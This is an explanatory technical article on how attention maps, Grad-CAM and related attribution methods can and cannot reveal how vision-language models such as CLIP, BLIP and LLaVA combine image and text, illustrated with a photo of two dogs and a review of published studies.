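# Attention maps, Grad-CAM and black-box attribution: what they can show about how multimodal models combine image and text

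## What are attention maps, Grad-CAM and cross-modal relationships?

A vision-language model takes images and text together and produces an output, usually text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such models into a visual encoder that turns an image into lists of numbers, a language model that handles the text, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those numbers. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and ask about medical scans.

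Attention maps and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) are the usual ways to picture which parts of the input a multimodal model has used. Each produces a heat map, which colours parts of the input by importance score. Modalities are kinds of input, such as image, text and sound. In a cross-modal relationship, the output depends on two modalities jointly. Heat maps are a doubtful guide to such relationships. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed research from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining multimodal models. They found that attention-based techniques were the most common, and that these often missed part of the interaction between modalities.

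The running example is a photo of two dogs, one white and one brown, with the question "Are both dogs white?" The answer is no, but neither the photo nor the question is enough to determine it alone. To answer properly, a model has to get the colour of each dog from the image and the condition that *both* be white from the text.

### From a photo and a question to an answer

The model processes its input in units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, so the question about the dogs is roughly five tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the common method for images, which cuts the picture into small squares called patches and treats each patch as if it were a word. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives HW/P² tokens, so a photo of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens.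 Each dog covers many patches, and no single token stands for "the brown dog".

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through the layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In its attention layers, every token takes in information from other tokens, in proportions that the layer computes for each input. This is called self-attention when a token draws only on tokens in its own sequence, and cross-attention when words draw on a separate sequence of image patches.

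*Weights* are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every photo and every question. *Activations* are the numbers that the layers compute for one particular input. A *gradient* is the rate at which a chosen output score would change if one activation rose slightly and all else stayed the same. Despite their name, "attention weights", the proportions just described, are activations, because the model computes them anew for each input.

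At the end, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the dogs, it might give "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.08. When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Researchers often take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and use this log probability instead. They can use either number to represent the answer when they study what it depended on.

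### Three ways of joining image and text

Models differ in where the photo and the question meet, and this decides what kind of map anyone can draw.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that keeps image and text apart until the end. One encoder turns the whole image into a single vector, another does the same for the whole text, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet raised the similarity for true pairs and lowered it for false ones. CLIP doesn't write answers, so to test it on the question about the dogs, one would have to offer two captions, say "two white dogs" and "a white dog and a brown dog", and see which scores higher. Words never attend to image patches inside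 CLIP, so there are no attention weights that link "white" to the brown dog. The score still depends on image and text jointly, but only through the final comparison.

BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) brings image information into the text much earlier. Each block of its text encoder has an extra cross-attention layer, in which the words take in information from the image patches. Every word of a question therefore has attention weights over the patches. Information passes only from image to text in this encoder, so the vectors for the patches are the same whatever the question is. To answer the question, BLIP encodes the image and the question into one joint representation and passes this to a decoder, which writes the answer.

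LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses no special layers to combine image and text. It multiplies image features from CLIP's encoder by a learned matrix to give them the same length as the word vectors. These image tokens then enter the language model alongside the question, and the ordinary self-attention layers process both. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of insertion the dominant paradigm, and *SAGE* (2026) still lists it as a dominant family of designs. Some models still use cross-attention, such as MOSS-VL, in which image and text interact only through 12 cross-attention layers set among 36 text-only layers (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026).

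Even with insertion, a token in most language models can draw only on what comes before it, because these models are causal. Google's Gemma 3 relaxes this restriction only within an image, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, so its image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows the image. If the photo of the dogs comes first, the model processes it without reference to "both" or "white" and can combine image and text only at the later tokens. Gemma 3 also condenses each image into 256 tokens, which limits how detailed a map over them can be.

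### What the two maps are

An attention map colours each patch by the attention weight from a chosen token to that patch. This is often the last token before the model produces its answer, such as "No". A transformer has many layers, each with several parallel sets of attention weights, so whoever draws the map has to pick some of these sets or average them.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, an older type of image model that scans a picture with small learned filters. The method takes the raw score of one chosen answer, weights the activations in a late layer by the gradient of that score, adds them up and keeps only the regions that raise the score. A Grad-CAM map is therefore specific to one answer, and the map for "No" can differ from the map for "Yes" on the same photo.

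### Looking, relying and combining

Selvaraju and colleagues described their heat map as showing "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". This description combines several claims. Suppose a map for the answer "No" highlights both dogs in an image. A viewer will probably conclude that the model looked at the dogs, that it relied on them, and that it checked their colours against the question. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

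*Where the model looked* is the easiest question to settle, provided that "looked" refers only to attention weights. An attention map shows those weights, so it answers the question more or less by definition.

*What the model relied on* depends on how its answer would change if the input changed. For example, would recolouring the brown dog white switch the answer to "Yes"? High attention to the dog does not guarantee that it would. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention inside and outside the image regions that people had marked as evidence for an answer. In several model families, attention in the deeper layers concentrated on the right regions even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same of Qwen2.5-VL, which attended to the relevant details in pictures of, for example, three-legged animals but still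 often gave a wrong count.

A model can also attend to the right object and still answer wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 sampled failures of LLaVA-1.5 on a test that asks whether an object is present. In about 15% of them, attention was focused on the object, such as a chair, but the model answered that there was none. Among the correct answers, about 22% came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. The model may have used the chair in its wrong answer and misread it, so the location of attention does not show what the model did with the information there.

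In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six widely used benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat all the frontier models on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. So a model can answer a question correctly from its wording alone. It is harder to establish whether a model that has the image still relies on the wording. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that this can't be observed from the output alone, so it compares each model's replies with and without the image as a proxy.

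*How image and text worked together* is a further question, because a model might rely on both without combining them. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One heat map highlights cloudy areas of the lung, and another highlights the word "cough". Both maps look sensible, but they don't show whether the model combined the two findings or relied on the word "cough" alone because it often accompanied pneumonia in the training data. Similarly, a map that highlights both dogs and another that highlights the words "both" and "white" don't show whether the model combined the image and the text.

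### Interaction, synergy and redundancy

The pair of maps leaves out the *interaction*, the part of the output's dependence on image and text that is not the sum of their separate effects. Some outputs involve no interaction. For example, a model that rates how cheerful a post is might add a little for a smiling face and a little for a happy word, with neither affecting how much the other adds. In the dog example, the photo alone gives no particular reason to say "No" and the question alone leaves the answer close to a guess, but together they nearly settle it. This is *synergy*, a positive interaction in which the parts add more together than they do separately.

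*Redundancy* is overlap, where either part alone would support the same output. If the photo had the caption "our white dog and our brown dog" and the question stayed the same, either the photo or the caption would be enough to answer it, and having both would add little. Redundancy makes it hard to tell which input the model relied on. Someone who removes the photo and still gets the answer "No" may wrongly conclude that the model never used the photo. The results of Asadi and colleagues call for the same caution, because they show what the text could have supported, which may be more than the models took from it when the image was present.

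In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that people who use heat maps as explanations assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The second assumption rules out interaction between parts, so heat maps have a built-in difficulty with cross-modal relationships. Jacovi and Goldberg report independence as a working assumption in the field, not necessarily one they endorse.

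### Faithfulness, plausibility and access

The same paper separates two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. A map that neatly highlights the two dogs is plausible. But if the model answered "No" because it tends to give that answer to questions that begin "Are both", the map is unfaithful, and one with no clear pattern might have been more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model arrived at it.

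They therefore argue that human opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will always have some counter-example. Researchers have to use indirect tests, such as erasing the supposedly important parts and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

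The available tests and maps depend on how much access one has to the model. A *white-box method*, such as attention maps or Grad-CAM, uses the model's weights, activations or gradients. A *black-box method* uses only inputs and outputs. For example, it might submit a question and a photo, perhaps with one dog covered up, and record the model's output. The term describes the access a method needs, not how hard the model is to understand, so one can also apply a black-box method to a model whose weights are public.

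CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA are *open-weight* models, meaning anyone can download the weights, run the model and read its activations. A *closed* model is one that a company offers as a service without releasing the weights, so only the company's staff can draw an attention map of it. Outsiders can still withhold the image and compare the answers, as Asadi and colleagues did with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

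## What does an attention map show, and what does it leave out?

An attention map shows one of several factors in the model's calculation. The other factors determine how much a brightly coloured patch contributes to the answer, and whether that contribution came from that part of the picture.

### One attention step

When a model like LLaVA answers the question about the dogs, it predicts "No" from the last token of the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, the parallel sets of attention weights mentioned earlier. In each head, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a learned matrix to get a *query*. It multiplies the vector of every token that the last one can draw on by two more learned matrices to get that token's *key* and *value*. The query and the keys determine how strongly the last token draws on each of these tokens, and the values are what it receives from them.

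For each token j, the model computes the dot product of the query q and the key k_j, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides this score by the square root of d, the number of entries in each list. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

α_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m / √d)

Suppose that only three patches are available, with scores of 1.8 for a patch of grass, 1.1 for a patch on the white dog and 0 for a patch on the brown dog. The weights are then about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An attention map colours the patches using only these weights.

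The model, however, goes on to multiply each value vector by its weight and add up the results. It multiplies the sum by another learned matrix, the output projection, which brings it back to the size of the token's own vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that these steps are linear, so one can apply the projection to each value vector first and write the head's output as a single weighted sum:

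output = Σ_j α_j f(x_j)

Here f(x_j) is token j's value vector after the output projection. Each token's contribution is the product of α_j and f(x_j), but the map shows only α_j. Suppose that at full weight the grass would raise the score for "No" by 0.1 and the brown dog would raise it by 2. If the grass has a weight of 0.6 and the brown dog has a weight of 0.1, the grass adds 0.06 and the brown dog adds 0.2. The map colours the grass six times as strongly, although the brown dog contributes more than three times as much. If the effect of f(x_j) on the score were negative, a brightly coloured patch would count against the answer, and the map would look the same.

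Finally, the model adds the outputs of all the heads to the token's existing vector through a residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer begins. The weights in a head add up to one however much the head changes the token's vector, so they don't show how much the whole step mattered. Kibria and colleagues note that residual connections carry a significant share of the information in a transformer and that research on explanations has largely neglected them.

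How far weights and contributions diverge depends on the token. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of f(x) in BERT, a text-only transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. It typically varied by about 22% around its average, which would distort a map only moderately. Earlier researchers had found that the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were high (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two factors cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. A low weight can also understate a token's contribution. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with low weights can have much longer value vectors than the rest. For example,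 a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

One fix is to colour each token by the length of α_j f(x_j) instead of by α_j. Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on a German-to-English translation system, and the new scores matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights had. But a vector's length doesn't show its direction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may not affect the choice between "No" and "Yes". The scores also describe only a single layer, while the answer comes out of the last one.

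### Choosing what to draw

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every token has 144 sets of attention weights, and vision-language models often have many more. Heads differ a great deal. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that some heads in LLaVA-type models concentrate on the object in the question, such as a skateboard, while others have weights scattered across the image. Averaging all the heads blurs the patterns of the focused ones. Picking the head with the most sensible picture favors a map that looks plausible, because the person picking already has an idea of where the model should look.

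The next choice is which query token's weights to show. Explaining "No" in a causal model requires the weights at the position just before it, because the model predicts "No" from there. The weights at "No" itself help predict the next token. Even at the right position, different layers may serve different purposes. When the translation system took in the English word "a" and produced "student", its earlier layers attended to the German word "ein", which matches "a", while later layers attended to "Schüler", which matches "student". If the answer has many words, their maps must also be combined somehow, and a plain average gives "the" as much weight as "brown".

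The colour scale can also hide how much attention the image received overall. Most software stretches a map so that its highest value is bright and its lowest is dark. If only 5% of the last token's attention went to the photo and the rest to the text, the map could look just as vivid as if 95% had gone to the photo. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding every head that puts less than 20% of its attention on the image.

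An attention map is not specific to an answer, whichever layer or head it comes from. The model computes the attention weights before it produces a word, so the map for the position before the answer is the same whether we use it to explain the 0.9 probability for "No" or the 0.08 for "Yes".

The architecture determines what the attention weights compare. CLIP has no attention between words and patches, so its only attention map over the photo comes from inside the image encoder and is the same whether the caption is "two white dogs" or "a white dog and a brown dog". In BLIP's cross-attention layers, a word's weights add up to one over the patches alone, so they can show which patches the word drew on most but not how much it drew on the image compared with the text. In LLaVA, the weights add up to one across patches and words together, so comparing the two is at least possible.

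In PaliGemma, a Google model, image and prompt tokens can attend to each other in both directions, as Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) explain in *DEX-AR*. An image patch can therefore take in information from the word "both" before the last token attends to that patch. If the last token gives the brown dog a high weight, it might be using information from the question as well as the photo, but the map would attribute all of it to the image.

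### When a position no longer stands for its patch

This mixing also happens within a single modality. After one layer, the vector at a given position contains information from every position it attended to, and each further layer mixes these vectors again. An attention map from a late layer still displays its weights on the original patches, as if each vector contained information from only its own patch.

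Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT blends information from different words. They used gradients to calculate how sensitive each vector inside the model was to each input word, then scaled the results for each vector to add up to one. After the first layer, the word at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at that position. This median fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, the largest contributor for about 30% of tokens was a different word.

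Even when a word contributes only a small share of its final vector, it can usually be identified from that vector. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to do this, and it succeeded for 93% of tokens. A vector near the output therefore still identifies the token it started from, but it also contains a lot of information from other positions. If the last token puts a high weight on a patch of the brown dog's ear, it may be taking in the colour of the ear, a comparison of the two dogs, or the fact that the scene is outdoors, and the weight doesn't show which. In LLaVA, this mixing begins before the language model receives the image, because CLIP's encoder is itself a transformer whose patches attend to one another.

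Brunner and colleagues' percentages shouldn't be applied to photos, because they were calculated on text using gradients, which measure only the effect of very small changes. But the mechanism is the same for photos, and it matters for the best-known argument about attention as an explanation.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They mostly used an older design, a recurrent network that processes text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

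"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. It compares the weights with gradients and with the change in output from leaving out one word at a time. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On a task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, it was around 0.1. The two other measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

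Jain and Wallace also changed only the attention weights in the trained network. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". The replacement weights emphasised "was", and the prediction stayed the same. The second heat map would give a reader a different and implausible explanation of the same decision. Diabetes was an exception because, when the notes did indicate the disease, a few words identified it, and moving weight off them changed the prediction.

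Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing and left them alone. Their objection was to the replaced weights. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so swapping them by hand, separately for each text, produces something that no trained model would do. Besides, they argued, a second explanation for a prediction does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own:

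- They fixed all weights to be equal and retrained. On the sports posts, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention was barely needed there and the task couldn't settle anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film reviews they were quite stable. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which made Jain and Wallace's replacements there look less remarkable.
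- They gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that handles each word without its context. On diabetes this network scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as when Jain and Wallace had changed them text by text. As guides for the simple network, the new weights did badly on three of the four tasks, with 0.503 on diabetes.

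Both arguments partly hold. The third test shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter, and that even a different network can use it. The fourth confirms that a properly trained model can reach the same predictions with rather different weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious. They conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants the explanation to be plausible or faithful. Jain and Wallace's warning therefore still mostly applies for a person who wants to know what a model relied on in a particular case.

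A less-noticed result from Jain and Wallace may be the most useful one for transformers. They repeated the correlation test with a network that does not mix words before the attention layer, and the agreement between attention weights and gradients on IMDb reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that mixing had lowered the agreement, because the network computes its weights over vectors that already depend on the whole text, while the heat map assigns those weights to single words. The same problem may affect vision-language models, which mix their tokens through dozens of layers.

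Brunner and colleagues proved directly for transformers that infinitely many attention maps can give exactly the same head output if the input has enough tokens. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one per token, in a space with a limited number of dimensions, 64 in BERT. If there are more tokens than dimensions, some of the vectors are combinations of others, so the weights can change without changing the sum. The weights must also stay positive and add up to one, which still leaves at least n − d_v − 1 independent ways to change them, where n is the number of tokens and d_v the number of dimensions. For a small photo split into 196 patches and a head with 64 dimensions, there are at least 131.

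The proof does not show that the alternative weights differ much from the originals, and they can differ only slightly where the originals are close to zero. Nor does it show that the model's own queries and keys could produce them, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this removes the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, consistent with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using a different method. The remaining values can be negative, so they are no longer proportions, and they still describe only one layer.

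In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether attention maps make people trust and rely on a model more appropriately, looking only at tasks where attention agrees with measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that attention cannot be an explanation, even in these tasks. Their question is separate from faithfulness, because a faithful map could fail such a test simply by being hard to use.

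### Attention sinks

The separator token is an early example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives high weights without being relevant. Softmax helps explain why sinks exist. It makes a head's weights add up to one, so the head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are useful. If the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output.

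Something similar happens in image transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced bright specks in the background of many of these models' attention maps to about 2% of tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, these tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, only in the larger versions and only after a third of the training. They occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as those in a stretch of plain background.

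To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a token with a long vector. Long tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but much better for identifying what the whole picture showed. On photos of aircraft, a classifier named the type correctly in 79.1% of cases from one long token, against 17.1% from an ordinary one. This is probably because the model learns to recognise patches with nothing new in them and reuses their positions to store information about the whole image.

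So a bright speck on the grass may correctly mark a token that the model uses, even though the information in that token has little to do with grass. To fix this, Darcet and colleagues retrained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. A single register was enough to remove the visible specks, and the long vectors disappeared from the patches. Registers had the same effect on the vectors in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Cleaner maps did not always help, however. With registers, a method that finds objects from the model's features improved greatly on DINOv2 but got slightly worse on OpenCLIP.

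*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids the expense of retraining a large model by identifying the neurons whose activations create the long vectors and editing those activations to imitate registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines the effect across a range of architectures and treats the longest 2% of vectors as outliers. Darcet and colleagues set their cut-off at a visible gap between two groups of vectors, but the newer rule selects 2% of tokens in any model, even one without a distinct group of long vectors. Counting outliers by this rule therefore can't show that a model has the problem without also checking whether the selected tokens behave unusually.

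Kang and colleagues found sinks in the language-model part of vision-language models. In LLaVA-1.5, certain image patches received high weights whichever word was the query. In one photo, the same irrelevant patches received high weights for both "knife" and "cup". Those patches had extreme values in fixed entries of their vectors (1415 and 2533 in this model). The same entries are extreme for the token that marks the beginning of a text, a well-known sink in language models, so the mechanism probably comes from the language model LLaVA is built on.

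Unlike Darcet and colleagues' long tokens, these visual sinks seem to pass on very little information. When attention weights were multiplied by value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, sinks contributed much less than other patches, and blocking the text's access to them hardly affected the model's performance. The map therefore overstates the token's importance as well as highlighting the wrong part of the image. Both kinds of token are mostly in the background, so a viewer cannot tell from the map whether a bright patch of sky holds a summary of the scene or very little information.

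Removing sinks from an attention map makes it easier to read, but also removes the evidence that a head was inactive. Sinks seem to matter to the model itself, too. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the weight on sinks, in both text and image, to the remaining patches. Accuracy rose a little on many benchmarks when they did this only in heads that focus on the image, but LLaVA-1.5 stopped producing usable answers when they did it in every head. Plausibly, many heads need a sink to stay inactive, and moving the weight makes them add irrelevant information.

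### Following attention through all the layers

Several methods try to correct the map by combining all the layers. The oldest in common use is *attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It averages the heads in each layer and assigns half of each token's total weight to the token itself, to represent the residual connection. It then multiplies the layers' tables of weights together. If the last token draws on patch A with a weight of 0.5, and patch A draws on patch B in the layer below with a weight of 0.4, this route adds 0.2 to patch B's share. Each input token's share is the sum over all such routes.

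Unlike a single layer's map, rollout accounts for mixing across layers. It still assumes that attention weight equals contribution at every step, that all heads matter equally, and that the residual connection always accounts for half. It therefore credits a sink in every layer where the sink receives weight. Shen (2025) notes in *GLIMPSE* that the repeated multiplication also amplifies noise in deep networks. Because rollout uses only the attention weights, it produces the same map for the answers "No" and "Yes".

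In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a method for two-modality transformers that uses gradients to make the map specific to an answer. In each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to that weight, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads. A sink whose weight has no influence on the answer has a gradient near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the map. The method then passes relevance through the layers by addition, whereas rollout multiplies.

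For models with separate image and text streams, it keeps four tables that record how relevant words are to words, patches to patches, patches to words and words to patches. At the start, every token is relevant only to itself, and the two tables that link the modalities are empty. Self-attention layers spread relevance within a modality. They also update the linking tables, because a word can gain relevance to a patch through another word. Cross-attention layers carry relevance from one modality to the other, and their updates account for earlier mixing within each modality. In a model like LLaVA, where patches and words form one sequence, a single table can hold all four.

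This is the closest that attention-based methods come to tracing a path between "white" and the brown dog. But the linking tables contain the strength of the routes between tokens, and don't measure the interaction between the photo and the question. Setting negative results to zero also hides everything that counted against the answer, and a gradient describes only what would happen if a weight changed very slightly. In practice, using every layer can also be a problem. When Shen applied the method to all the layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a large open-weight model, its maps ran opposite to where people look for the answer. Using only the last 12 layers produced modest agreement.

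*Layer-wise relevance propagation* works backwards from the output. It distributes the score for "No" over the tokens of each earlier layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. Softmax breaks the simplest versions of these rules, which makes the maps unstable. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for operations particular to transformers, including softmax and the multiplication of attention weights by values. This lets it account for both factors in the attention formula and for the feed-forward networks, which rollout ignores.

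The rules are partly conventions. When a weight is multiplied by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. In the dog example, the grass added 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, but that number doesn't determine how much is due to the weight and how much to the value. An equal split is reasonable, but another rule could also preserve the total and give a different map. Shen argues that this family of methods adds more complexity than benefit, citing a 2021 comparison by Chefer and colleagues. That comparison predates AttnLRP, and Shen did not test AttnLRP against GLIMPSE.

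### Maps for whole answers

The methods so far explain one output token at a time, but LLaVA and its successors write sentences. Bousselham and colleagues designed DEX-AR for this case. For each generated word, at each layer, DEX-AR gets a provisional score for that word by passing the model's intermediate vector through the final step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word scores. It then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights and keeps the part that concerns the image.

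DEX-AR then filters both heads and words. It weights each head by its largest gradient on any patch minus its largest gradient on any text token, and drops the head if the result is negative. It applies the same subtraction to whole words. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", this is meant to let "woman", "floral" and "dress" shape the final map and to filter out "the" and "is".

The method assumes that a step trained on the model's finished vectors also works on half-finished ones. The filters are a more serious problem for studying how image and text combine. Suppose that, in every head, the answer "No" depends slightly more on the word "both" than on any single image patch. DEX-AR would then drop all the heads, and "No" would contribute nothing to the map, even if the answer also depended heavily on the brown dog. The filters make the map of the image's role cleaner by removing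 the cases where the text mattered more.

Shen's GLIMPSE makes one map of the image and one of the prompt. It starts from Chefer and colleagues' product of attention weight and positive gradient, but instead of averaging the heads equally, it gives more weight to those whose attention falls where the gradients are large. It also weights the layers, partly by the size of their gradients and partly by a fixed preference for later ones. It then adds up relevance through the layers to score how strongly each generated word depends on each image patch and each word of the prompt. In the image map, a generated word counts for more if the model gave it a high probability and if it is closely tied to the prompt. The prompt map uses the word's ties to the image instead of its ties to the prompt. GLIMPSE needs one backward pass through the model for every generated word.

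The agreement between GLIMPSE's maps and human attention depends heavily on the method's preference for later layers. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen added this preference, which the transformer itself does not have, and reports the settings that scored best. The agreement therefore comes partly from tuning and is weak evidence of what the model relied on.

GLIMPSE also gives each generated word a "cross-modal relevance" score. It multiplies the word's weight in the image map by its weight in the prompt map and takes the square root. The score is high when a word is strongly linked to both the photo and the question. The score for "No" would be high if the model checked each dog's colour against the word "both", but also if the brown patches and the words "Are both" each independently made "No" a little more likely.

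## What does Grad-CAM measure, and does it still work in transformers?

Grad-CAM traces a model's score for a chosen answer back to the image. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, where each step has a fairly clear meaning. Transformers have no exact counterpart to the layer that Grad-CAM uses, and researchers have chosen many different substitutes, often without explaining why.

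### From a score to a heat map

Each learned filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, called a *feature map* or *channel*, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. In the photo of the dogs, one channel might respond to brown fur and another to grass. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, which responds to objects and their parts but still preserves their locations. In VGG-16, an image classifier common at the time, each channel in this layer is a 14 by 14 grid.

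The method has four steps:

1. Take the raw score y of the chosen answer and compute its gradient with respect to every cell of every channel.
2. Average the gradients over the cells of each channel k to get one weight for the whole channel: w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij. Here A^k_ij is the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A^k), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.
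4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photo by interpolating between cells.

The last step makes the map look more precise than it is. In a photo 224 pixels wide, each of the 14 columns covers 16 pixels, so the smooth outline around a dog comes from the interpolation.

The averaging in the second step comes from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks with a particular ending. These networks average each channel over the whole picture, multiply the result by a learned weight u_k and add up the channels. Their score, apart from a constant, is therefore

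y = Σ_k u_k (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij = (1/Z) Σ_ij (Σ_k u_k A^k_ij)

The sum in the last brackets is the contribution of a single cell, and the contributions of all the cells add up to the score. The gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it does not change it, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the method to networks in which the gradient differs from cell to cell and the average is only an approximation.

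### When the average hides a channel

Suppose a network has to answer "Is the brown dog on the left?", and one of its channels detects brown fur on a two-by-two grid. Brown fur on the left raises the score for "Yes", and brown fur on the right lowers it.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient for "Yes" | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Top right | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
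| Bottom left | 2 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the score is a weighted sum, this channel adds 3 − 1 + 2 − 0 = 4 to it. But the channel's gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives it a weight of zero and leaves it out of the map, even though it determines the answer.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. If the gradients were +3 on the left and −1 on the right, their average would be +1, and Grad-CAM would colour each cell in proportion to its activation. The top right cell would then count as support for "Yes", although brown fur there would lower the score.

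Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H = Σ_k (∂y/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell, as in the last column of the table. The HiResCAM map is provably exact for a network that ends in one fully connected layer. Such a network's score is a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant. The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight, so HiResCAM shows the weighted terms that the network adds up.

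The guarantee applies only at the last convolutional layer of these networks. Many popular designs, including the standard ResNets, average each channel before the final fully connected layer, and for them CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers. Models that answer questions about photos are usually in this last group, because they have to merge the image with the question after the convolutional layers.

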